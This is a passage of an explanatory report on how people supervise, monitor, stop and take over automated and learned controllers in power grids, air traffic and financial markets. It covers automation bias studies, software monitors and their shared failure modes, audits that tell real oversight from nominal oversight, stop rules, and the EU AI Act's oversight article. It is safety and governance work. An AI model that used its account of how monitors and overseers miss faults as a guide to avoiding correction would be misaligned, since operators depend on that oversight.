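During the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked servicemen to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report every double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. Bainbridge cites his work to support the claim that nobody can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. His figures suggest a milder decline, since the men still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps in the second half-hour. However, the double steps occurred many times an hour, whereas control room operators may go years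 without seeing a serious fault.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

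| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the results measure how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI and can't predict the error rate in a real hospital.

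Other people trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy with the general public. People followed wrong advice at a rate of only 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. The experiment did not test whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no warning. Missing such a problem is the more likely failure in a control room where the automation acts without giving advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A regulator probably could not apply a single figure to every control room.

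Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested the situation closest to grid supervision. They had 204 students control simulated air traffic in three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict and left the student to decide, while for the other half it resolved conflicts by itself. In both cases it handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six without warning.

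Students whose automation acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it missed, though they did not fix significantly fewer. Twelve seconds might be harmless when the aircraft are several minutes apart, but it is four times as long as the British grid would take to reach 48.8 hertz in the earlier example. Students were also 1.75 times less likely to fix a missed conflict for each one-point rise in workload above their own average, on a ten-point scale. They were beginners, and their automation failed on one conflict in five, so they had far more reason to stay alert than the supervisor of a system that fails once a year.

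There are fewer studies of professionals, and they provide less evidence about errors. In simulations by Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli, 34 air traffic controllers worked with an AI system that suggested how to separate aircraft. Whether the advice matched a controller's own style affected how readily the controller accepted it. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the controllers were open to the system but reluctant to rely on its solutions without inspecting them first. Procter, who has been observing British controllers at work, found in *Trustworthy AI* (2025) that they use imperfect tools safely because they know where the tools fail.

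So far, however, air traffic controllers have only supervised systems that advise them. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Britain's air traffic service, report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in operation automates a controller's decisions. Power grids are at a similar point. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI advice tools in a grid control room, which offers several plans for relieving an overloaded line and lets the operator choose. So although there is good evidence that people monitor automation imperfectly, there is hardly any about how experienced grid staff would supervise a learned controller that acts by itself.

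### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must also take over when the automation fails, usually because something unusual has happened, so the job then calls for more skill than it did before automation.

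Meanwhile, the operator gets less practice. Experienced process operators change a setting with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and correct. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again. Knowledge of how a plant behaves also fades without use, and it never fully develops in people taught only in a classroom. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

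Operators who step in only when an alarm sounds also don't know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators responding to an alarm can't prepare this way, so if they have to act quickly, they act on minimal information.

Monitoring is no easier, because if the computer makes better decisions than people can, they can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". This is a strong argument against asking a person to verify each action of an optimiser, but a weaker one against the supervision that Gaube and colleagues call systemic. An operator may not know whether a particular feeder was the best one to cut, but can still see that the same district has lost power three times this week.

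Great improvements in automation since 1983 have made her final irony more relevant. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training their operators. A utility that installs a better controller and cuts its training budget is doing the opposite of what she recommended. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a dependable automatic response rather than relying on operators. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

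### When oversight provides false comfort

If people monitor poorly, a rule that requires human oversight could do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2022) argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policy documents and found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests they can't do so reliably. The requirement then helps to justify a faulty algorithm, and when the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame onto a junior employee.

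Green writes about government decisions on individuals, such as bail and welfare, where a person considers each case. Grid decisions must be made too quickly for that, but the danger is similar. A utility might defend an unreliable load-shedding controller by pointing to the staff who watch it around the clock, even though they can't stop it in time.

Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic about the research, describing the results as mixed and citing cases in which operators did catch a machine's errors. But Green's proposal doesn't depend on people always failing. He wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before starting. Ofgem's refusal to lower the grid's minimum inertia until NESO supplied better evidence resembles part of this procedure, but not the public approval.

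The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions about oversight that often prove wrong. The table pairs each with an invented example from a control room.

| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail in a control room |
|---|---|
| The system will stay within the conditions it was built for | A heatwave pushes demand beyond anything in the training data |
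| It will hand unusual cases to a person | The controller has no means of recognising an unusual case |
| Automation doesn't affect human judgement | Operators see the recommended plan before forming a view |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Operators approve every plan within seconds |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An override needs the consent of a manager who is asleep |
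| People and machines do better together | Operators delay the machine without improving its choices |
| Operators have a workable way to override | The command takes longer than the emergency |
| Explanations improve oversight | A neat explanation makes bad advice more convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Managers cut testing because somebody is watching |
| Operators know what to do | Nobody has written down when to intervene |
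| Operators are able to do it | The fault comes after six uneventful hours |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Bonuses reward low spending on reserve |

The EDPS supports the list with real cases, mostly from outside infrastructure. In Poland, employment advisers could formally override a program that sorted job seekers into categories, but they were overworked and undertrained, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong treatment recommendations did more damage when a simple explanation came with them. In 2018, the safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television programme when the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators faulted Uber as well, because its system did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention.

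### What makes supervision work better

Giving each supervisor fewer systems to watch can help more than it might seem to. Imagine that one person supervises twelve districts, and each needs three minutes of attention 1.5 times an hour. That adds up to 54 minutes of work per hour. If the calls come at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

average wait = time per call × busy share / (1 − busy share)

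The supervisor is busy 90% of the time, so a problem waits 27 minutes on average before anyone looks at it. With six districts, the supervisor is busy 45% of the time and the average wait drops to about two and a half minutes. If a storm doubles the number of calls, the wait with six districts rises back to 27 minutes, so a company should set the number of districts for a bad day. Supervisors can use their spare time on quiet days for training.

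Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or, where that would be absurd, giving them simulator practice. A crude simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Simulators cannot cover unforeseen faults, so she recommended teaching general diagnostic strategies as well as set responses. The EDPS also wants training to include examples of the automation failing, because research suggests that this can reduce automation bias.

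Deliberate test faults are more contentious. Airport scanners sometimes insert a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then immediately show the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends this approach for keeping people attentive. Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail artificially would destroy the operator's trust in it. The two positions are compatible if the test changes what the operator has to find but leaves the automation working normally, as the fictional weapon does.

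An operator who responds to a simulated overload during a control-room test could disconnect real customers, so the test software has to intercept the command before it reaches any equipment. Frequent tests may also lead operators to assume that every fault is a test. If tests come once a week and real faults once a year, about 98 per cent of apparent faults are tests.

Operators also need to feel free to intervene without fear. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can make people more careful, but that an operator who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. A company could offset this by asking for a reason just as often when operators accept the machine's advice as when they override it. After an accident, the EDPS would have investigators ask why the system produced so many alerts before asking why one person missed one.

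Good job design can make the work less numbing. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to settle borderline cases. The workshops recorded how people felt, not how many errors they caught, but Procter's air traffic controllers seem to work similarly. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) therefore recommends protecting controllers' expertise and training them in the strengths and limits of any AI system that joins them.

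Engineers can also make the machine easier to supervise. Carvell and colleagues tested two automated air traffic controllers on exercises adapted from the course for British trainees, and instructors graded them much as they grade students. The course teaches trainees to give instructions that should keep aircraft safely apart without further instruction. A machine that does this gives its supervisor time to think. Grid software could likewise prioritize switching plans that stay safe for the next ten minutes without another command.

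### Software that monitors other software

If people are too slow and too easily bored to supervise the automation, software can monitor it instead and check every action without tiring. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare events, and even "alarms on alarms", but she also asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working.

Somebody has to decide how sensitive the monitor should be. A monitor that checks a controller once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, staff get about 53 false alarms a year. With four real faults a year, only about one alarm in 14 is genuine, even if the monitor catches every fault. A higher alarm threshold might reduce the false alarms to five but miss one of the four faults. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how quickly staff stop taking alarms seriously, neither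 of which the monitor can determine.

A monitor may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the controller fails once in 100 emergencies, and the monitor misses one failure in 100. If their errors are independent, a failure gets past both once in 10,000 emergencies. But if one in ten of the controller's failures has a cause that also makes the monitor miss it, such as a faulty sensor or a gap in shared training data, a failure gets past both about once in 900 emergencies. Engineers can reduce this overlap by giving the monitor its own sensors and having a different team build it with different methods, though two teams can still share a wrong belief about how the grid behaves.

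This leaves people with fewer things to watch, but they still have to set the thresholds, test the monitor with known faults, and investigate cases where it and the controller disagree. They should also check the monitor after a long period without alarms, since a broken monitor can look the same on the screen as a healthy grid.

### Telling real supervision from nominal supervision

An auditor might begin by measuring how often supervisors agree with the machine. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations 95 per cent of the time. Such a high rate is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the officers had stopped using their own judgment.

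If two supervisors each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each rejects 50, both agree with the machine 95 per cent of the time. But the first may have rejected 40 of the wrong ones and 10 good ones, while the second rejected 50 at random and so caught two or three of the wrong ones. Their agreement rates don't show that only the first is supervising the machine. To tell them apart, an auditor needs cases with known answers, from later investigations or planted tests. Twenty planted faults are enough to be informative, because someone who notices faults only half the time has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching 18 or more.

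Fast automation may give staff no recommendations to reject, so the auditor has to look at what they did beforehand and whether they could have done anything else.

| What to check | Sign of real supervision | Sign of nominal supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to limits | Staff tightened them before some risky hours and can explain why | Limits move only after an accident |
| Knowledge of the system | Staff can name conditions in which it fails | Staff know only its average accuracy |
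| Time spent | Hard cases take longer than easy ones | Every case takes a few seconds |
| Test faults | Staff catch most of them and discuss the rest | Nobody runs tests |
| After an override | Engineers look for a fault in the system | Only the operator has to explain |
| Staffing | Enough people for a storm | Enough people for an average day |

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who monitors what, what information they have and what power they have to act. When they filled it in for a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. The same problem could easily arise in a control room where the shift team, the software supplier and a compliance office share supervision.

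An auditor can also replay some of last year's riskiest hours in a simulator with the supervisors' actions removed. If the grid does just as well, the supervisors made no difference in those hours. The automation may simply have needed no help, so the sample should include hours when it performed badly.

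## Slowing, stopping and taking over

A supervisor who notices a problem still needs a way to act on it. People can slow a fast process to a speed they can follow, they can stop it, or they can take over and run it themselves. Most experience with slowing comes from financial markets, where a trade can usually wait a few minutes without putting anyone in danger.

### Five seconds in the futures market

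On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, an event known as the Flash Crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account of how it began. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster when trading volume rose, even if the rise came from heavy selling.

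Trading firms that buy and quickly resell could absorb only a little of this selling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The rest had to go to buyers willing to hold for longer, but by 2:45:28 buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It triggers when a chain of automatic orders, each setting off the next, would move the price by more than 6 index points, which was about half a per cent at the time. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place, and an auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

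CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, says the pause let buyers return and so led to the rally that followed. The company was defending its own safeguard, and prices might have recovered anyway, but the timing supports its account. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, so the pause probably helped mainly by giving trading programs, and a few alert traders, time to place new orders. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news.

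The pause also covered only futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. The stock exchanges' market-wide halt did not take effect because it required a fall of 10 per cent and the market had fallen 9 per cent.

### The halts now in force

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved lower triggers in 2012. It made them permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). Separate limits apply to individual shares.

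| Halt | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close before 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes without trading |
| Whole market, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes without trading |
| Whole market, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% at any time | No trading for the rest of the day |
| One share, daytime | Price stays at its limit for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause |
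| One share, overnight | None; the listing exchange decides | No trading in that share until the night session ends |

The daytime limits follow a share's average price over the last five minutes. For a large company whose shares have averaged $25, they are 5 per cent either side, at $23.75 and $26.25. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the exchanges that run the scheme, records 97,195 occasions in 2025 when a share reached a limit and 10,763 pauses. Traders cleared the problem within the 15 seconds in nearly nine cases out of ten.

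People play an active part in market-wide halts, even though the triggers are automatic. On each of the four days in March 2020 when a level 1 halt took effect, the exchanges opened a conference call with regulators before the index had fallen 7 per cent and kept it open until trading resumed. Reopening can also need judgement, and NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that the exchange's appointed market makers can run the auction by hand if conditions call for it. Some member firms must also join an industry-wide rehearsal at least once a year, and NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) reminded them of one scheduled for 11 April.

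American exchanges will begin overnight trading late on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The overnight rules rely more on human judgement than the daytime rules do. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), trading venues must have procedures to prevent trades more than about 20 per cent away from the evening's prices, but reaching that limit doesn't trigger a pause. The exchange that lists the share may halt trading in it, for instance if orders keep arriving outside the limits. This lets the exchange judge whether a price move reflects real news or a thin market, provided its overnight staff are watching and willing to act.

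### Do halts calm a market?

The exchanges studied the March 2020 trading halts and concluded that the halts had calmed trading. The SEC found the evidence inconclusive because three of the four halts came soon after the market opened, which left almost no earlier trading to compare, and because share prices normally swing less as the morning goes on. The SEC kept the halts because the exchanges had stopped and restarted trading in good order, without apparent harm.

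Critics argue that a trading halt can speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. Investors who expect a halt sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares while bad news arrives. Their selling pushes the price closer to the trigger, which leads more investors to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived it from a mathematical model and found matching patterns in market data. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and found that price swings grew at an increasing rate as the index approached a trigger.

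In January 2016 China introduced a trading halt triggered by a 5 per cent fall in the market index. It took effect on two of the first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) suggests that different limits can reinforce each other. In a small group of shares, one measure of the pull of each share's own upper price limit grew sixfold as the index neared the market-wide trigger.

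The American exchanges found no magnet effect in March 2020. After each halt the index fell further, to between 8 and 12.2 per cent below the previous close, but never reached the next trigger at 13. On another day it fell 6.07 per cent and recovered before reaching the trigger at 7. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the exchanges examined where prices stopped, while Chen and colleagues examined how sharply they moved on the way. But prices swing more in any steep fall, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra movement the trigger caused.

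Using price as the trigger may be part of the trouble. In 1988 the first market-wide halt required a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12 per cent. By July 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5 per cent. Switching to percentages solved that problem, but regulators still can't tell from a price fall alone whether traders are panicking or reacting sensibly to bad news. Chen told Vereckey that the market probably would have been fine without the halts of March 2020, and that regulators should look for more direct signs of disorder. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows mathematically that a trigger based on volatility has milder side effects than one based on price. The E-mini safeguard came closer to measuring disorder directly in 2010, when it responded to a lack of buyers although prices had not fallen far enough to trigger a market-wide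 halt.

Such rushes can happen outside finance too. If a water company announces that it will cut the supply in two hours, customers will fill baths and buckets, and the pressure may fail before the cut.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital needed to stop its software and had no procedure for doing so. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an update of the program that sent the firm's orders to market. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm had moved the code that signalled to this function that an order was complete, and had not tested the function afterwards.

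When the market opened, a signal meant for the new code activated the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected that they had gone through. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the program ran. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed the firm close to bankruptcy.

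Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the screen didn't show the limit and nothing stopped trading when the account passed it. Engineers then searched for the fault while the program kept trading. They guessed that the new code had caused the fault and removed it from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run the old function as well.

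Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. An automatic cut-off at the account's $2 million limit would have triggered within a second, and even one at $200 million would have triggered within a minute and a half. The firm knew how to build such cut-offs, because another of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

The rule that Knight broke was already in force. The SEC had adopted it in 2010, and it requires brokers with direct access to the market to:

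- block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit;
- block orders that are plainly wrong or duplicated;
- review these controls regularly, with a yearly certificate from the chief executive.

In the Knight case, the SEC added that a firm like Knight needs to give its engineers clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight settled without admitting the findings and agreed to have independent consultants review its controls. European rules in force since January 2018 go further and require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill" function, which cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

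Stopping the program did not undo the trades, however. Knight still needed money and people to unwind billions of dollars of positions.

### When switching off is dangerous

In physical infrastructure, stopping an automated controller can cut off a service people still need, such as water, whereas a trading firm can disconnect without this effect. The fallback state, which a system enters when automation fails or someone switches it off, therefore needs to be designed as carefully as normal operation.

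Three reactors at Fukushima in Japan stopped automatically, as intended, when an earthquake struck in March 2011. But reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the tsunami that followed disabled the backup power for cooling, so all three melted down.

The right fallback depends on what people still need from the system. A valve that supplies cooling water should usually open when its controller fails, while one that adds a toxic chemical should close. The table gives other cases.

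| What staff switch off | What could go wrong | A safer fallback | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned controller on a grid | Its last settings stay in place while demand changes | Fixed rules with wider safety margins | Engineers who keep the rules up to date |
| A hospital's prescribing system | Nurses can't see doses or allergies | A recent read-only copy, then paper charts | Staff who have practised with paper |
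| Central control of water pumps | Tanks run dry or overflow | Local controllers that hold the tank levels | Crews who can reach and operate each site |

Ireland's health service faced the second case in May 2021, when it switched off all its computer systems to contain a ransomware attack. Shutting down was probably the right decision, but hospitals lost access to records and test results, had to cancel appointments, and worked on paper for weeks. Full recovery took about four months.

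A fallback that relies on people also needs enough of them. Suppose a water company has 40 pumping stations, and a crew takes 90 minutes to reach one and start it by hand. Ten crews can start them all in six hours, which is soon enough if the tanks hold eight hours of water. With only six crews, the work takes ten and a half hours, and some districts run dry even though every station has a manual mode.

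In December 2015, attackers remotely opened breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within about six hours because they could still drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. A more modern company might have found this harder if none of its staff had ever switched a substation by hand. Rehearsals are the best way to find out whether staff can do it, and they need to include practical problems such as a locked gate, a dead phone or a generator that won't start.

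### Two instructions over Überlingen

Taking over creates a different danger, because for a while the person and the machine may both be giving instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at the same height towards the same point above Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried automatic collision warning systems, which coordinate to tell one aircraft to climb and the other to descend.

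| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | The system in each aircraft warns of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The system tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, both descending |

The Boeing's crew obeyed the system. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, but the crew obeyed the controller instead. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

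The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had obeyed the system, because the Tupolev would have passed above the Boeing. The controller's instruction would probably also have worked if there had been no system, because the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed below it. The controller could not see what the system had told the crews, so he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft. The Boeing's crew reported their descent about 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not register the report.

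German investigators found that the rules for deciding which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions. Similar conflicting instructions had nearly caused two Japanese airliners to collide seventeen months earlier.

The control centre in Zurich was running in a fallback state that night. Work on its radar computers had disabled the controller's visual collision alert. Its main telephone line was also being worked on, so German controllers who saw the danger tried to ring but could not get through. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Each condition might have been tolerable alone, but nobody had worked out whether one person could manage them all together.

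In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, settled which instruction takes priority. A pilot must follow the system's instruction to climb or descend even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall or nearby ground still take priority over the system's instruction. Once the pilot reports the manoeuvre, the controller must stop directing that aircraft up or down until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Engineers later changed the software so that it can reverse its instructions when one aircraft goes the wrong way.

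This rule gives the system priority over the controller because it has more precise and more recent data on the two aircraft's relative heights, only seconds remain, and its instructions work only if both crews follow them. The rule doesn't imply that machines judge better than controllers in general. Giving software the same priority where those conditions are missing can be deadly. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, software reacting to a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it, and 346 people died. Boeing's redesigned software compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the controls.

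### Writing a stop rule

A designer must decide who may stop the system, on what evidence and how quickly, what happens after a stop, and whose decision stands if people disagree. These answers depend on one another. For example, if the fallback is safe and well rehearsed, a mistaken stop does little harm, so a junior operator can have the authority to order one.

The evidence needed depends on how fast harm builds up. Let p be the chance that the fault is real, L the harm per minute while it continues, and S the cost of a needless stop. Investigating before stopping is worthwhile, on average, only if it takes less than

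t = (1 − p) × S / (p × L)

Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. Suppose its staff thought a real fault was as likely as not, and a needless stop would have cost $1 million. They had six seconds to investigate, so they should have disconnected at once and looked for the cause afterwards. At the same odds, if a doubtful pump controller does £1,000 of harm a minute and a needless stop costs £200,000, the company has 200 minutes to investigate. The formula assumes the harm builds up steadily. It gives the wrong answer if, for example, a tank overflows after ten minutes, and the time budget then sets the limit.

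Here is an invented rule for a learned controller that redirects power to relieve overloaded lines.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may stop it | Any operator on shift, without asking; restarting takes an operator and an engineer |
| On what evidence | Three vetoes from the runtime monitor in ten minutes, or a command that nobody can explain |
| How quickly | The controller sends no further commands after one second |
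| What happens next | Fixed rules run the lines for at least 30 minutes; operators then take over if necessary |
| Who prevails | Protection relays over everyone; the operator over the controller |

Restarting requires two people because there is usually pressure to return to normal operation, and the operator who ordered the stop may feel embarrassed. The rule should also protect an operator whose stop proves unnecessary.

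The 30 minutes of fixed rules give operators time to find out what the grid has been doing before they take over. An operator is not a usable fallback if the automation can't keep the system safe during the handover, or if the operator hasn't run the lines by hand for years. In either case, the company needs another automatic layer.

Relays rank first in the last row because they protect equipment in a fraction of a second and do little else. The operator ranks above the learned controller because there are minutes to decide how to redirect power, and the operator may know about a repair crew on a line or a fire beneath it. Load shedding doesn't allow that much time, so the automatic equipment would have to take priority over the operator.

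A priority rule works only if the operator and the software can both detect when it applies. The controller's screen should show at once that an operator has taken over, and the software should stop sending commands so that they don't conflict with the operator's. Any neighbouring control room that shares the lines should get the same message, because its staff may otherwise try to correct the same overload in the opposite direction.

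## Checking the arrangement against laws and standards

Once a company has decided who may stop its controller and what takes over afterwards, it still has to check whether the law accepts the arrangement. Lawmakers writing about AI since 2024 have concentrated on the person overseeing the system, while engineers who write standards for grids and factories have long accepted that some equipment must act before anyone could approve it. A learned controller that disconnects customers has to satisfy both groups.

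### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

Most duties in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, concern "high-risk" systems. These duties fall on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 2 covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex III does not list flood barriers or stock exchanges. Aircraft and railways have their own EU safety laws, and the AI Act's oversight rules don't apply to them directly.

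The EU AI Act does not cover fixed load-shedding relays, such as one that opens at 48.8 hertz, however much harm they do. It defines an AI system as one that infers its outputs, and its introductory text excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The relays that operated during the Iberian blackout therefore fall outside the Act.

How the law treats a learned controller depends on whether it counts as a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council redefined that term in July 2026, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for efficiency, convenience or similar purposes doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

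The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would limit the term to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous conditions, limiting damage or supervising another safety system. *Recital 55* of the Act also mentions systems that directly protect people's health and safety. The difference matters for load shedding, because a power cut can kill a patient on a ventilator without damaging any grid equipment. The Commission wrote the draft in May, before the new definition became law, and guidelines can't override the Act.

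The Commission also counts a system as high-risk only if a member state has formally identified the company using it as critical. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the same AI system falls outside the rules when another company uses it. A small network company could therefore run an identical controller with none of these duties, even though its customers would be just as exposed.

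The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, shows where it would draw the line.

| AI system | High-risk in the Commission's view? |
|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Predicts outages and warns the control centre | No |
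| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart, since both inform a person who then decides. The forecasting example matters more because demand forecasts help determine which power stations run. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead market players and affect grid stability, but it finds no direct link to harm, so the Act may leave out some of the AI that already influences grids most.

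### When the rules start

No infrastructure company has to meet the high-risk rules yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI built into separately regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. A private grid company that installs a learned controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the oversight rules. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant change in design. If it doesn't, a controller could remain exempt even after retraining has made it behave quite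 differently.

### What Article 14 asks of a person

The rules on human oversight are in Article 14 of the Act. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
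- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each action of an infrastructure system, such as a power cut. Lawmakers could have included an approval rule, as they did for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm a match from those systems before the deployer acts on it.

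The ability to override an output is the hardest requirement to meet in seconds. On a strict reading, an operator must be able to cancel any individual disconnection, which is impossible if the grid will fail in three seconds. But the text also says that the abilities it requires should be "appropriate and proportionate", and that oversight should suit the system's autonomy and context. A looser reading requires only that operators can switch the controller off before a risky afternoon and reconnect customers after a mistake.

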